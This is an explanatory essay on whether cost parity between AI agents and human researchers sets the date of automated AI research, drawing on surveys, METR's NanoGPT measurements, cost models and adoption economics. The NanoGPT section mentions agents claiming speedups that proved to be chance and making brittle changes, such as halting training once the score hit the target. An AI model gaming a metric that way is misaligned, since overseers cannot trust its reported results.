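# Why cost parity with human labor may not set the timing of automated AI research

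## What cost parity means and why it is taken as a date

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to make AI systems more capable, cheaper to run or safer. Much of it happens inside the few companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are known as AI laboratories. The laboratories want AI systems to take over the research, and forecasters try to predict when that will happen. Some forecasters estimate when an AI system will do a researcher's work equally well for the same money, a point called cost parity, and treat that as the date when AI research becomes automated. This inference depends on several assumptions.

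### The work and what goes into it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, would learn arithmetic faster if it saw easy sums before hard ones. She first has to choose this idea over a dozen others, because her laboratory has computing power to test only a few. She then designs a test that trains two small models on the same sums, in order of difficulty for one and shuffled for the other. She writes the code and assembles the sums. Running the test may only mean starting a program and waiting, but with a large model she has to spread the job over many machines, watch for signs of failure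 and step in during training. Finally, she judges whether the ordering helped or the result was luck, and whether it would still help in a model a thousand times larger, which shapes what she tries next.

People are one input to this work, and computing power enters it in two ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate inputs to better algorithms. Experiment compute trains and tests models to find out whether an idea works, as with the two arithmetic models. Inference compute runs models after their training, including models that do research. A bakery developing a new loaf pays for the baker's hours and for the oven time of the trial loaves. If an AI system took the baker's place, the bakery would pay for inference compute instead of wages, but it would still need the oven.

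Outsiders know little about how laboratories divide their money among these inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. They found no data on the share that goes to inference compute for research, so outsiders cannot tell from the laboratories' budgets how much AI labor they already buy.

The AI systems that might stand in for researchers are agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a small unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The customer therefore pays for an agent's failed attempts as well as the one that succeeds.

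### Being able to do the work and doing it

Cost parity is the point at which an AI system produces a piece of work, at equal quality, for the same total cost as a human. A dishwasher reaches cost parity with a kitchen helper when the machine, its electricity and the time someone spends loading it cost as much per clean plate as the helper's pay. Cost parity is specific to a piece of work, and it can also depend on the budget. An agent may be cheaper for a small job but more expensive for a large one. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a human and an agent make equal progress on the same problem. Above it, the human makes more progress for the same money.

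Automatability applies the same comparison to research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues call AI R&D automatable when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost. Their definition includes the warning "Automatability does not imply automation." Companies might keep employing people because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it. A supermarket that could run every till as a self-checkout, at the same cost and with the same service, might still keep cashiers at half of them.

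Automated AI research, by contrast, is defined by who does the work. AI systems choose the questions, run the experiments and judge the results without depending on human researchers. Some systems already carry out every step of research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, writes and runs the code, analyzes the data, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. This is good evidence that AI can carry out the steps in sequence, but weak evidence that a laboratory could do without its staff, because a workshop paper has to meet a far lower standard than research that improves a leading model.

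### Where forecasters put cost

The best-known forecasts with a cost test come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast from 1,714 answers gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another question concerned "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast from 774 answers gave this a 50% chance by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the two dates were 2060 and 2164.

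The two later dates are 69 years apart, although both survey questions contained the same cost test and the same instruction: "Think feasibility, not adoption." Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the dates should nearly coincide. The wording of the questions contradicts reading the gap as an adoption lag, meaning the time between a stated starting point and widespread use. For LED bulbs, the adoption lag counted from cost parity would run from the year they became the cheaper buy to the year most homes had switched. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nonetheless treats the gap roughly as an adoption lag, describing full automation of labor as a milestone that requires economic deployment as well as capability.

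Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ, and they also found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. They suspect that framing had an effect. They also point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the question about all occupations came after several about single jobs. In the preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have been thinking of adoption despite being instructed otherwise. If so, the 69 years include some adoption lag, but nobody can tell how much. Phrasing affected the answers in other ways too. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

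So the survey is a record of opinion in 2023, and a shaky one on timing. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, more answers fell under computer and mathematical work than under any other category. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect nearly the opposite, that AI R&D may well be automated before most other work.

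The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer survey, uses a looser cost test. In April and May 2026, its panel answered questions about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at an inference cost of no more than five times that of equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. A milestone that allows a fivefold cost can arrive well before cost parity. If the cost of the AI's work halved every year, it would take a little over two years to fall from five times the human cost to parity.

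AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* is stricter. It starts from an AI system's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the system completes at a given success rate, and also requires the system to finish the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a human.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, uses "parity" in a different sense, based on what would happen to a sector if either the humans or the AI systems disappeared. AI research reaches *adequacy* when AI systems could make some progress, however slow, with no humans at all. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing all the humans, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would speed progress up. Farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors still need people to run them, although yields would collapse without tractors. At parity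 in this sense, humans may still be better at many important subtasks, and AI work need not cost the same as human work. Cost becomes decisive only at supremacy, where people contribute less than the overhead of working with them. Cotra's example is chess, where a computer alone now wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner.

Cotra guessed that adequacy in AI research would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. Cotra also remarked that nobody would bother to hand research over as soon as AI systems were barely adequate, so reaching that milestone would not by itself change how research is done.

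A forecast from November 2026 uses a similar comparison of workforces. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without any AI. That choice would depend on speed and quality as well as cost, so the date could come before or after cost parity.

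### The argument from parity to a date

Anyone who reads a date for automated AI research off a cost comparison relies on five premises:

1. AI systems do the tasks of AI research as well as human researchers do.
2. They do them at a lower cost.
3. Laboratories minimize the cost of their research.
4. Laboratories can switch from people to AI systems at once.
5. Research then speeds up in proportion to the labor that AI adds.

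Cost parity marks the threshold of the second premise: costs are equal on that day and favor the AI afterward.

It is fairly easy to believe that AI systems will match human researchers, because the work is almost entirely digital and much of it can be clearly scored. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that laboratories have unmatched data on their own ways of working. They report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023, but that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. AI systems therefore match researchers on some tasks before others, and a single date for research as a whole can only mean the date when they match researchers on the last task that a laboratory cannot do without.

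The argument that automated research will be cheap rests on copying. It takes decades to educate one researcher, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its inference compute allows, at all hours. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reach expert level at about the running cost of today's systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption about running cost, since a system that needed a hundred times as many tokens to reach expert level would yield a hundredth of that workforce.

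Economists commonly assume that firms minimize cost, and a laboratory with a large payroll has an obvious reason to, but a company that values a month's lead more than the extra expense will buy AI work while it still costs more than human work. A laboratory in a race may be in this position, like a household with a burst pipe that pays the emergency plumber's rate without waiting for a cheaper quote. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies describe each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

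Switching at once seems more plausible for software than it was for machinery. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. A laboratory could still be held back by complementary investment, the spending on equipment, skills, procedures or organization that a new technology needs before it is worth using, as an electric car needs a charging point at home. It could also be held back by the reorganization cost, the one-time cost of changing how work is done, such as the month an office loses to moving records and retraining staff when it replaces its accounting software. A laboratory might have to decide which agents may start large jobs on its cluster, and who is responsible for a result that no person has checked.

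The premise that research speeds up in proportion to labor rests on a simple thought experiment, which Chan, Winter and colleagues also use. If today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so multiplying them should speed it up. Whether it does depends on how well labor can substitute for everything else that research uses. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes, such as butter and margarine, and below 1 for complements, such as left and right shoes, where more of one is of little use without more of the other. If agents and experiment compute are like left and right shoes, a million cheap agents will spend most of their time waiting for compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues list other limits as well: returns diminish as the easier discoveries run out, some tasks may be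 hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more however many agents there are.

A date taken from cost parity can be wrong in either direction. It is too early if laboratories need time to reorganize, or if something other than labor limits research. It is too late if laboratories pay extra for speed and automate work before AI is cheaper than people. Both errors can occur in the same laboratory, which might have agents write its code long before cost parity and still have people choose its research questions long after.

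Research can also accelerate before anyone has automated it. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Yet Chan, Winter and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own figures, AI systems completed only 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026 with no more than high-level human supervision.

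## Measuring the cost of AI research against human research

Cost parity depends on the task and the budget, so a forecaster who gives a single year for it has in effect assumed one task and one budget. An agent may be better value than a human researcher for speeding up a data-loading script but worse value for inventing a new training method.

### The cost of one accepted result

A laboratory pays for an agent's failed attempts as well as its successful ones, so token prices alone don't give the cost of a result. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If an agent succeeds half the time at $10 per attempt, each correct answer costs $20 on average. If it never succeeds, the cost is infinite, however cheap its tokens are. For human labor, the paper assumes a qualified expert who nearly always gets the answer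 right, so it counts only the expert's pay for the hours worked.

Erol and colleagues used test questions with known answers, which cost almost nothing to mark. Research results take longer to judge, and an agent often has to run experiments to get them. Adding both costs gives:

> cost per accepted result = (tokens + experiment compute + checking hours × wage) ÷ share of attempts accepted

An accepted result is one that the person responsible for the work would actually use.

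Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours at $150 an hour, or $450. An agent uses $40 of tokens per attempt and needs no experiment compute. Someone spends half an hour checking each attempt, which costs $75, and accepts half of them. The agent's cost per accepted result is ($40 + $75) ÷ 0.5, or $230. If each attempt takes an hour and a half to check and token prices stay the same, the cost is ($40 + $225) ÷ 0.5, or $530, and the researcher is cheaper.

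Even with free tokens, the agent would not be cheaper in the second case. Checking alone costs $225 ÷ 0.5 = $450 per accepted result, the same as the researcher. However low token prices fall, an agent is cheaper only if the hours spent checking each attempt are fewer than the hours the task takes by hand multiplied by the share of attempts accepted. Here that limit is an hour and a half. Higher salaries do not change the limit, because the same wage applies to the checking and the work.

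Experiment compute also reduces the agent's cost advantage, because failed attempts use it too. If each attempt at the same task needs $200 of computing time for a test, a researcher who gets it right the first time costs $650. The agent, with half an hour of checking, costs ($40 + $200 + $75) ÷ 0.5, or $630, so its advantage shrinks from $220 to $20.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that failed attempts are discarded. The first assumption fails when a task is beyond the agent. An average acceptance rate of 50% might describe an agent that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, in which case retrying the hard ones wastes money. The second assumption is often too pessimistic, since a researcher may be able to finish what the agent started. METR's survey *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026) points to measures that add the cost of expert review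 and human rework to the cost of the model.

A laboratory can also let the agent try once and have the researcher do the job if it fails. In the example, this costs $340 on average, which is $115 for the attempt plus half of the researcher's $450. With the longer check, the average rises to $490. The break-even point is the same as with retries, so the formula still shows whether trying the agent first saves money.

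Agents' work is usually accepted less often than benchmark scores suggest. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of the software projects behind SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents, would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written fixes that passed its automatic tests. If that holds for a laboratory's own code, an estimate based on passing tests understates the agent's cost per accepted fix by about half.

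### How the cost grows with the length of the task

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. *AIChipBench* (2026) tests agents on designing AI chips. In one set of trials, the design had to work correctly over a set number of steps, and raising that number from one to 16 reduced the accepted attempts from 252 to 115 out of 288. Limits on time, tool calls and output tokens cut many attempts short, and raising those limits by 50% increased the accepted attempts at 16 steps to 169. If every attempt had used its full allowance, the cost per accepted 16-step design would have been about the same in both cases, at 2.5 standard allowances under the normal limits and 2.6 under the larger ones.

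Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, modeled an agent whose cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's grows linearly. If an agent's chance of success halves with every additional hour of human-equivalent work, and each such hour costs $5 in tokens against $150 for a person, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about five hours, leaving out the cost of checking. Halving the token price extends that limit by only one hour. Doubling the agent's reliability, so that its chance of success halves every two hours, extends it to almost ten.

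Stakenborg concluded that price cuts alone cannot shift the boundary much, and published an updated model a day later, after a comment by the philosopher Toby Ord. The exponential growth of cost with task length depends on throwing away failed attempts. If someone can check the work halfway and keep the good part, a long task becomes a series of short ones and the cost grows much more slowly.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart of performance against spending to work out what agents cost per hour of human-equivalent work. Human software engineers cost at best $120 an hour. Each agent was cheapest at a particular task length, its "sweet spot", where the rate ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The rate climbed steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour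 on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

Those upper figures are probably much too high. The chart shows the length of task a model can complete half the time under a given spending cap per task. A few expensive successes on very long tasks raise that length, so the cap has to be large enough to pay for them. Ord then divided this cap by a much shorter task length. In METR's records of individual runs, successful attempts at tasks near a model's horizon cost far less than a person would, and the ratio of model cost to human cost did not rise from one model to the next. Ord also warned that the prices used for OpenAI's models were estimates.

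For coding tasks that an agent can do, tokens have been a small part of the cost comparison. The agent's cost approaches the human's when the agent rarely succeeds or when someone has to spend hours checking whether it did.

### METR's measurement on NanoGPT

In *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026), METR compared the costs of AI and human research over a range of budgets, using a problem that people had already worked on for two years. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which AI and humans do equally well. To find it, METR counted spending on tokens and experiment compute as well as labor.

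The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The work resembles laboratories' research on training large models, and at least one invention from it, the Muon optimizer, is now used in much larger models. But the speedrun is tiny by comparison, and anyone can verify an improvement cheaply.

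METR first estimated what progress costs when people make it. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken them about 140 hours and cut the training time by 9.8% in total. It also had a language model estimate the hours behind every recent record and scaled these estimates up to match what the contributors remembered. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The hours needed per 1% improvement had stayed surprisingly steady since early 2025.

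Then METR ran six models as agents, each starting from record 78, set in March 2026, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips for experiments. Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Because training times vary by chance, an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that only look faster, so METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. The reruns showed that the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were due to chance, and both models had a horizon of zero.

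The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and $2,300. People would have achieved an improvement of about 4% for $10,000 at METR's rate.

METR also asked the maintainer of the speedrun to review the two best models' work. He would have accepted roughly 70% of their ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how training data reaches the chips, which the model had found by studying its own logs. He said most of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He rejected some changes as brittle, such as stopping training as soon as the score reached the target.

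The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. A tenfold difference in human cost therefore changes the horizon 120-fold. Most of that change occurs between $1,000 and $2,500, and METR warns in its survey that the horizon can be unstable when the agent's curve and the person's have similar slopes. The estimate of human cost could easily be too low. One of the two contributors estimated that he had spent another 500 hours during the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR left out. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the records METR asked about.

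Leaving out the contributors' computing costs matters less. Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 in total, or roughly $300 per record, compared with about $3,600 per record for labor.

Some of the study's other limits could make agents look worse than they are. METR thought its own setup was inefficient, and record 78 already contained improvements by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find. The study also tested agents only on their own, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone. Other limits could make agents look better than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on this contest, and METR discarded an earlier set of runs that started from record 12 after finding that the models probably remembered later records.

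### Why agents lead at first and then fall behind

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing a research problem to an apple tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the high ones. A person is slower but can reach them all. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, A and H are the amounts spent on agents and humans, and a and h are the rates at which that money finds apples, then:

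> share of apples left = λ·e^(−aA − hH) + (1 − λ)·e^(−hH)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only the person can.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and picks those ten times as fast as a person for the same money (a = 1 and h = 0.1 per $1,000). For $1,000, the agent picks 25% of the tree and the person a little under 10%. The agent's second $1,000 adds only another 9%, and its third 3%, because fewer of the apples it can reach are left. The expenditure horizon is just above $5,000, where both have picked about 40%. Beyond it, the person keeps picking, while the agent has almost nothing left within reach.

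A second run of an agent does not double the gain, because it looks for the same improvements as the first. A person starting a second week of work still has plenty of improvements within reach, although they too gradually find fewer. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up the software that AI runs on, offers a related comparison. It gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the same total chip time either as one long run or as two or four short ones, of which only the best counted. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. Several short runs kept up only on the smallest pieces of code.

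The model also implies that a laboratory should switch from agents to people well before its spending reaches the expenditure horizon. In the example, after about $1,800, another dollar spent on the agent yields less than a dollar spent on the person. A laboratory with $5,000 that spends $1,800 on the agent and the rest on the person gets 52% of the apples, compared with about 40% from either alone. METR's survey therefore also describes a measure of cost saving, the most that using an agent instead of a person can save in reaching the same result.

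Each new AI model can make improvements that earlier ones couldn't, so its release yields a burst of cheap progress that then runs out. The size of the burst depends on the kind of research. Cunningham and Shetty treat most improvements to the training of large models as hard to find, because it takes a long and expensive run to learn whether a change works at scale. They treat many improvements to the prompting of a finished model as easy to find. Parity would then come at different times in different parts of AI research, and at small budgets before large ones. Their model of research is deliberately simple, and leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments and the possibility that a human discovery makes new, easy improvements available to agents.

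If agents could make every improvement that humans can and still made progress faster per dollar, the two curves would never cross and there would be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this held across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI R&D by many definitions. Cunningham and colleagues would call it automatability, which can hold while laboratories still use people.

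### Newer models

The best agents in METR's study, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, already have several successors, but METR's notes up to 16 November 2026 list no later measurement of the horizon. The closest comparison for a newer model is in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same separate agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

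Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on each task to reach the same score (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their time at $119 an hour. The agent is already well past cost parity on these tasks, and any budget at which people might overtake it is larger than those Jaffe and Sherburn tested.

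However, these tasks suit agents unusually well. A program scores each attempt, usually in under ten minutes, so the checking term in the formula is close to zero. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the scores.

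Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Forty hours on one chip may be too short for anyone to find new methods, which is the work where people would be expected to justify their pay.

The cost of an agent's work also depends on how it is set up. Jaffe and Sherburn reused text that the model designing the experiments had already processed, which cut that model's token bill about fivefold with no change in measured performance. An agent may also stop long before it has spent its budget. In the two projects described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents spent less than half of their token budget, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline. METR had to prompt its agents to keep going. An evaluator who ends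 the run when the agent stops will measure a lower score at a lower cost, and may misplace the crossing point.

### Three prices for the same tokens

All of these comparisons use the price customers would pay for tokens. A laboratory that runs its own models does not pay that price, and the difference can move the date of cost parity by years.

In September 2026, OpenAI valued its researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges customers, which, as The Rundown AI pointed out, does not disclose what OpenAI pays to run them. The running cost of a token depends on how busy the chips are. A chip reads the whole model from memory at each step of generating text, and one read can serve many requests, so tokens cost much less to produce on a full chip than on one that is half idle. According to PitchBook (2026), a price cut without better hardware or fuller chips comes out of the seller's profit.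 A low list price may therefore be subsidized by the seller.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the gap. According to Sacra, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, which means it spent about 58 cents on them per dollar of revenue. That spending covered more than serving customers, so the tokens it sold must have cost even less to produce.

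Running cost is the right figure for a laboratory with spare chips. If all its chips are busy, assigning one to an agent means giving up another use of that chip. The laboratory could have used it to sell tokens to customers, in which case the agent costs roughly the lost revenue. Or it could have run an experiment for its own researchers, which might be worth more than any customer would pay.

Suppose an agent's attempt at the three-hour task uses $400 of tokens at list price, takes half an hour to check, and succeeds half the time. Suppose also that running the model costs the laboratory a quarter of the list price, that using the same chips for experiments would be worth twice the list price, and that the list price, the running cost and the value in experiments all halve every year. The agent matches the researcher's $450 when the tokens for one attempt cost $150.

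| How the laboratory values the tokens | Tokens per attempt | Cost per accepted result | Date of cost parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own running cost | $100 | $350 | 7 months ago |
| The list price | $400 | $950 | in 17 months |
| The value of the chips in experiments | $800 | $1,750 | in 29 months |

The figures are invented, but the three-year spread comes entirely from the choice of price. A university group that buys tokens from a laboratory pays the list price. The laboratory's own cost moves between the other two rows as its chips become busy or idle, so it could reach parity at night and lose it in the morning.

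At least one laboratory has recently been short of chips. Sacra reports that Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter, which the company attributed mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing. A company that pays extra for short-term computing probably has little idle capacity, so its average running cost understates the cost of another hour of agent work.

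## Why firms delay after a technology becomes cheaper

A forecaster who predicted every price correctly could work out when AI becomes the cheaper way to do research. But firms often keep a more expensive method for years after a cheaper one becomes available, mostly for good reasons. Their old equipment may still work, they may have too little work to justify reorganizing, or they may expect a better technology next year. A new method may also require heavy spending on skills and procedures before it saves money. Each reason applies only under certain conditions, which may or may not hold in an AI laboratory.

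### Equipment the firm already owns

Suppose a courier owns a diesel van that costs 30 cents per kilometer in fuel and repairs. A new electric van would cost 45 cents per kilometer, with 20 cents for running it and 25 cents for buying it. A new diesel van would cost 50 cents, with 30 cents for running it and 20 cents for buying it, so anyone starting a courier business today would choose the electric one. The courier keeps driving her diesel van because she has already paid for it, and running it costs less than buying and running an electric one.

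A firm generally keeps an old method as long as running it costs less than buying and running the new one. The electric van has passed cost parity for new buyers, but it would have to get a third cheaper before the courier scrapped a working diesel van. Otherwise she switches when the diesel van wears out. If vans last 15 years and a country's vans are spread evenly over all ages, one in fifteen needs replacing each year, so more than half are still diesel after seven years.

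Reselling old equipment can shorten the delay. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compares the yearly benefit of a replacement with its one-time cost minus the old equipment's resale value. Resale helps only firms that sell early, because second-hand prices fall once everyone wants to sell.

A researcher's salary is a running cost, unlike the purchase price of a van. A laboratory that replaces her with agents stops paying her when she leaves, and loses only what it spent on hiring and training her. Sunk costs should therefore delay the automation of research less than they delayed the replacement of machinery. They can even favor agents when a laboratory has already bought chips that are sitting idle.

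### Too little work to justify the switch

A firm pays its reorganization cost once, however much work it then does the new way. Suppose a firm spends 100 a year to produce 100 units by the old method. The new method would cost 80 a year for the same output, and switching would cost 150. Firms use a discount rate because money today is worth more than money later. At a rate of 10%, 110 next year is worth 100 today, and saving 20 in every future year is worth 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 today. So switching gains the firm 200 − 150 = 50.

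A firm that produces only 50 units a year would save 10 a year, worth 100 today, so it would lose 50 by switching. Switching breaks even at 75 units a year. Both firms face the same prices, and the new method is cheaper per unit for both.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) call the break-even point the minimum viable scale. Their paper, *Beyond AI Exposure*, is an early measurement of the gap between what AI could do and what would be profitable for a firm to have it do. They chose computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, because they could estimate its costs better than those of other kinds of AI.

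The study identified 420 tasks in a US government database of about 1,000 occupations that a vision system might take over, such as inspecting products for defects. People who knew the tasks were surveyed about how accurate a worker has to be, with an average of nine answers per task. The study used their answers to estimate the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years, then compared this with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task. Because the system only has to be as good as the worker, the decision to automate depends on cost.

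Of US jobs outside farming, 36% had at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% had one that was worth automating for the firm. Tasks worth automating made up 23% of what firms paid workers for vision tasks.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients are fresh. A camera and a trained model could do this and save about $14,000 a year. They estimate that the engineering work for a typical system costs $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance. At a 5% discount rate, a bakery would need about 220 bakers to recover these costs within five years. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, it would need about 55.

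Most employees work in firms far too small to automate much of their vision work profitably. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and even a firm the size of Walmart would leave about 15% of it to people. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article by some of the same researchers, attributes this to the cost of adapting a model to each firm's products and images, even when a general model is available off the shelf.

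The estimate takes its engineering costs from a single case study and applies them to every task. For about 40% of the tasks, Svanberg and colleagues also had to extrapolate to accuracies above any in their data. Still, when they varied one cost assumption at a time, the share worth automating never rose above 33%. More importantly, the result may not carry over to today's general-purpose models, which need less adapting. Svanberg and colleagues expected language to generalize across settings much better than vision.

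They also assumed that a system either replaces the worker on a task or does nothing. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) lets the firm choose how accurate a system to buy. The cost of accuracy rises steeply near perfection, so the cheapest arrangement is often a fairly good system with a person handling its errors. Li and colleagues calculate from costs that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating for a single firm, mostly through systems that do part of a task. They did not observe firms making the choice. But if the cost of accuracy rises similarly for research tasks, a laboratory could pass cost parity on most of the work and still keep its researchers indefinitely, because automating the last part would cost more than it saved.

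### Waiting for next year's version

The firm that produces 100 units gains 50 by switching now, but it may gain more by waiting. Suppose it expects next year's version of the new method to cost 60 a year instead of 80, and switching to that version to cost another 150.

If the firm switches now and again next year, the first switch is worth 50. The second saves a further 20 a year and is worth 50 next year, or 45 today. Together they are worth 95. If the firm waits a year, it gives up one year's saving and then goes straight from 100 to 60. That saves 40 a year, which is worth 400. Subtracting the switching cost of 150 leaves 250 next year, or 227 today, so waiting is the best choice.

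If a switch costs only 5, the firm should switch now and again next year, because doing so is worth 372 in total, compared with 359 for waiting.

| Cost of each switch | Switch now, never again | Switch now and again next year | Wait a year, then switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 95 | 227 |
| 5 | 195 | 372 | 359 |

If a firm will switch next year anyway, switching now only lowers this year's costs from 100 to 80. That saving of 20 comes in over the year and is worth about 18 today. The firm should switch now if switching costs less than 18 and wait if it costs more. The new method is cheaper than the old one in both cases, so the size of the reorganization cost decides whether cost parity determines when the firm switches.

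The wait can last longer than a year. If the cost of the new method started at 80 and halved every year, and each switch cost 150, the firm would do best to wait three years. If each switch cost 5, it would do best to start immediately.

Uncertainty about future costs makes waiting even more attractive. Suppose next year's version will cost either 30 or 90, with equal probability. The average is still 60, but waiting is worth 250 instead of 227, because a firm that has waited can keep its old method if the new version costs 90.

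The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in the 1970s that the best time to adopt a technology is "heavily influenced by expectations" about later improvements. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021) quotes this remark and suggests that such expectations may help explain why steamships, oxygen steelmaking, solar power and hybrid cars spread slowly.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026) applies it to AI. In its model a firm can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait, and the choice depends heavily on the share of next year's improvement that a system installed today can absorb without a new reorganization. If the firm learns nothing extra from deploying, faster progress favors waiting whenever that share is smaller than the probability that adopting next year will be worthwhile. In the example above, a firm whose system absorbed the whole improvement at no cost would gain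 232 by switching now, slightly more than the 227 from waiting. An office that uses a chatbot through a standard window is in roughly this position because it gets the next model without doing anything, unlike an office that has rewritten its forms and checks around how one AI model behaves.

A pilot lets a firm learn about a technology without committing to it. If a pilot costs 20 and cuts the cost of next year's switch from 150 to 100, it is worth about 25 to the firm. So a laboratory that tries out agents in all its work without relying on them for any of it could still be acting sensibly long after cost parity.

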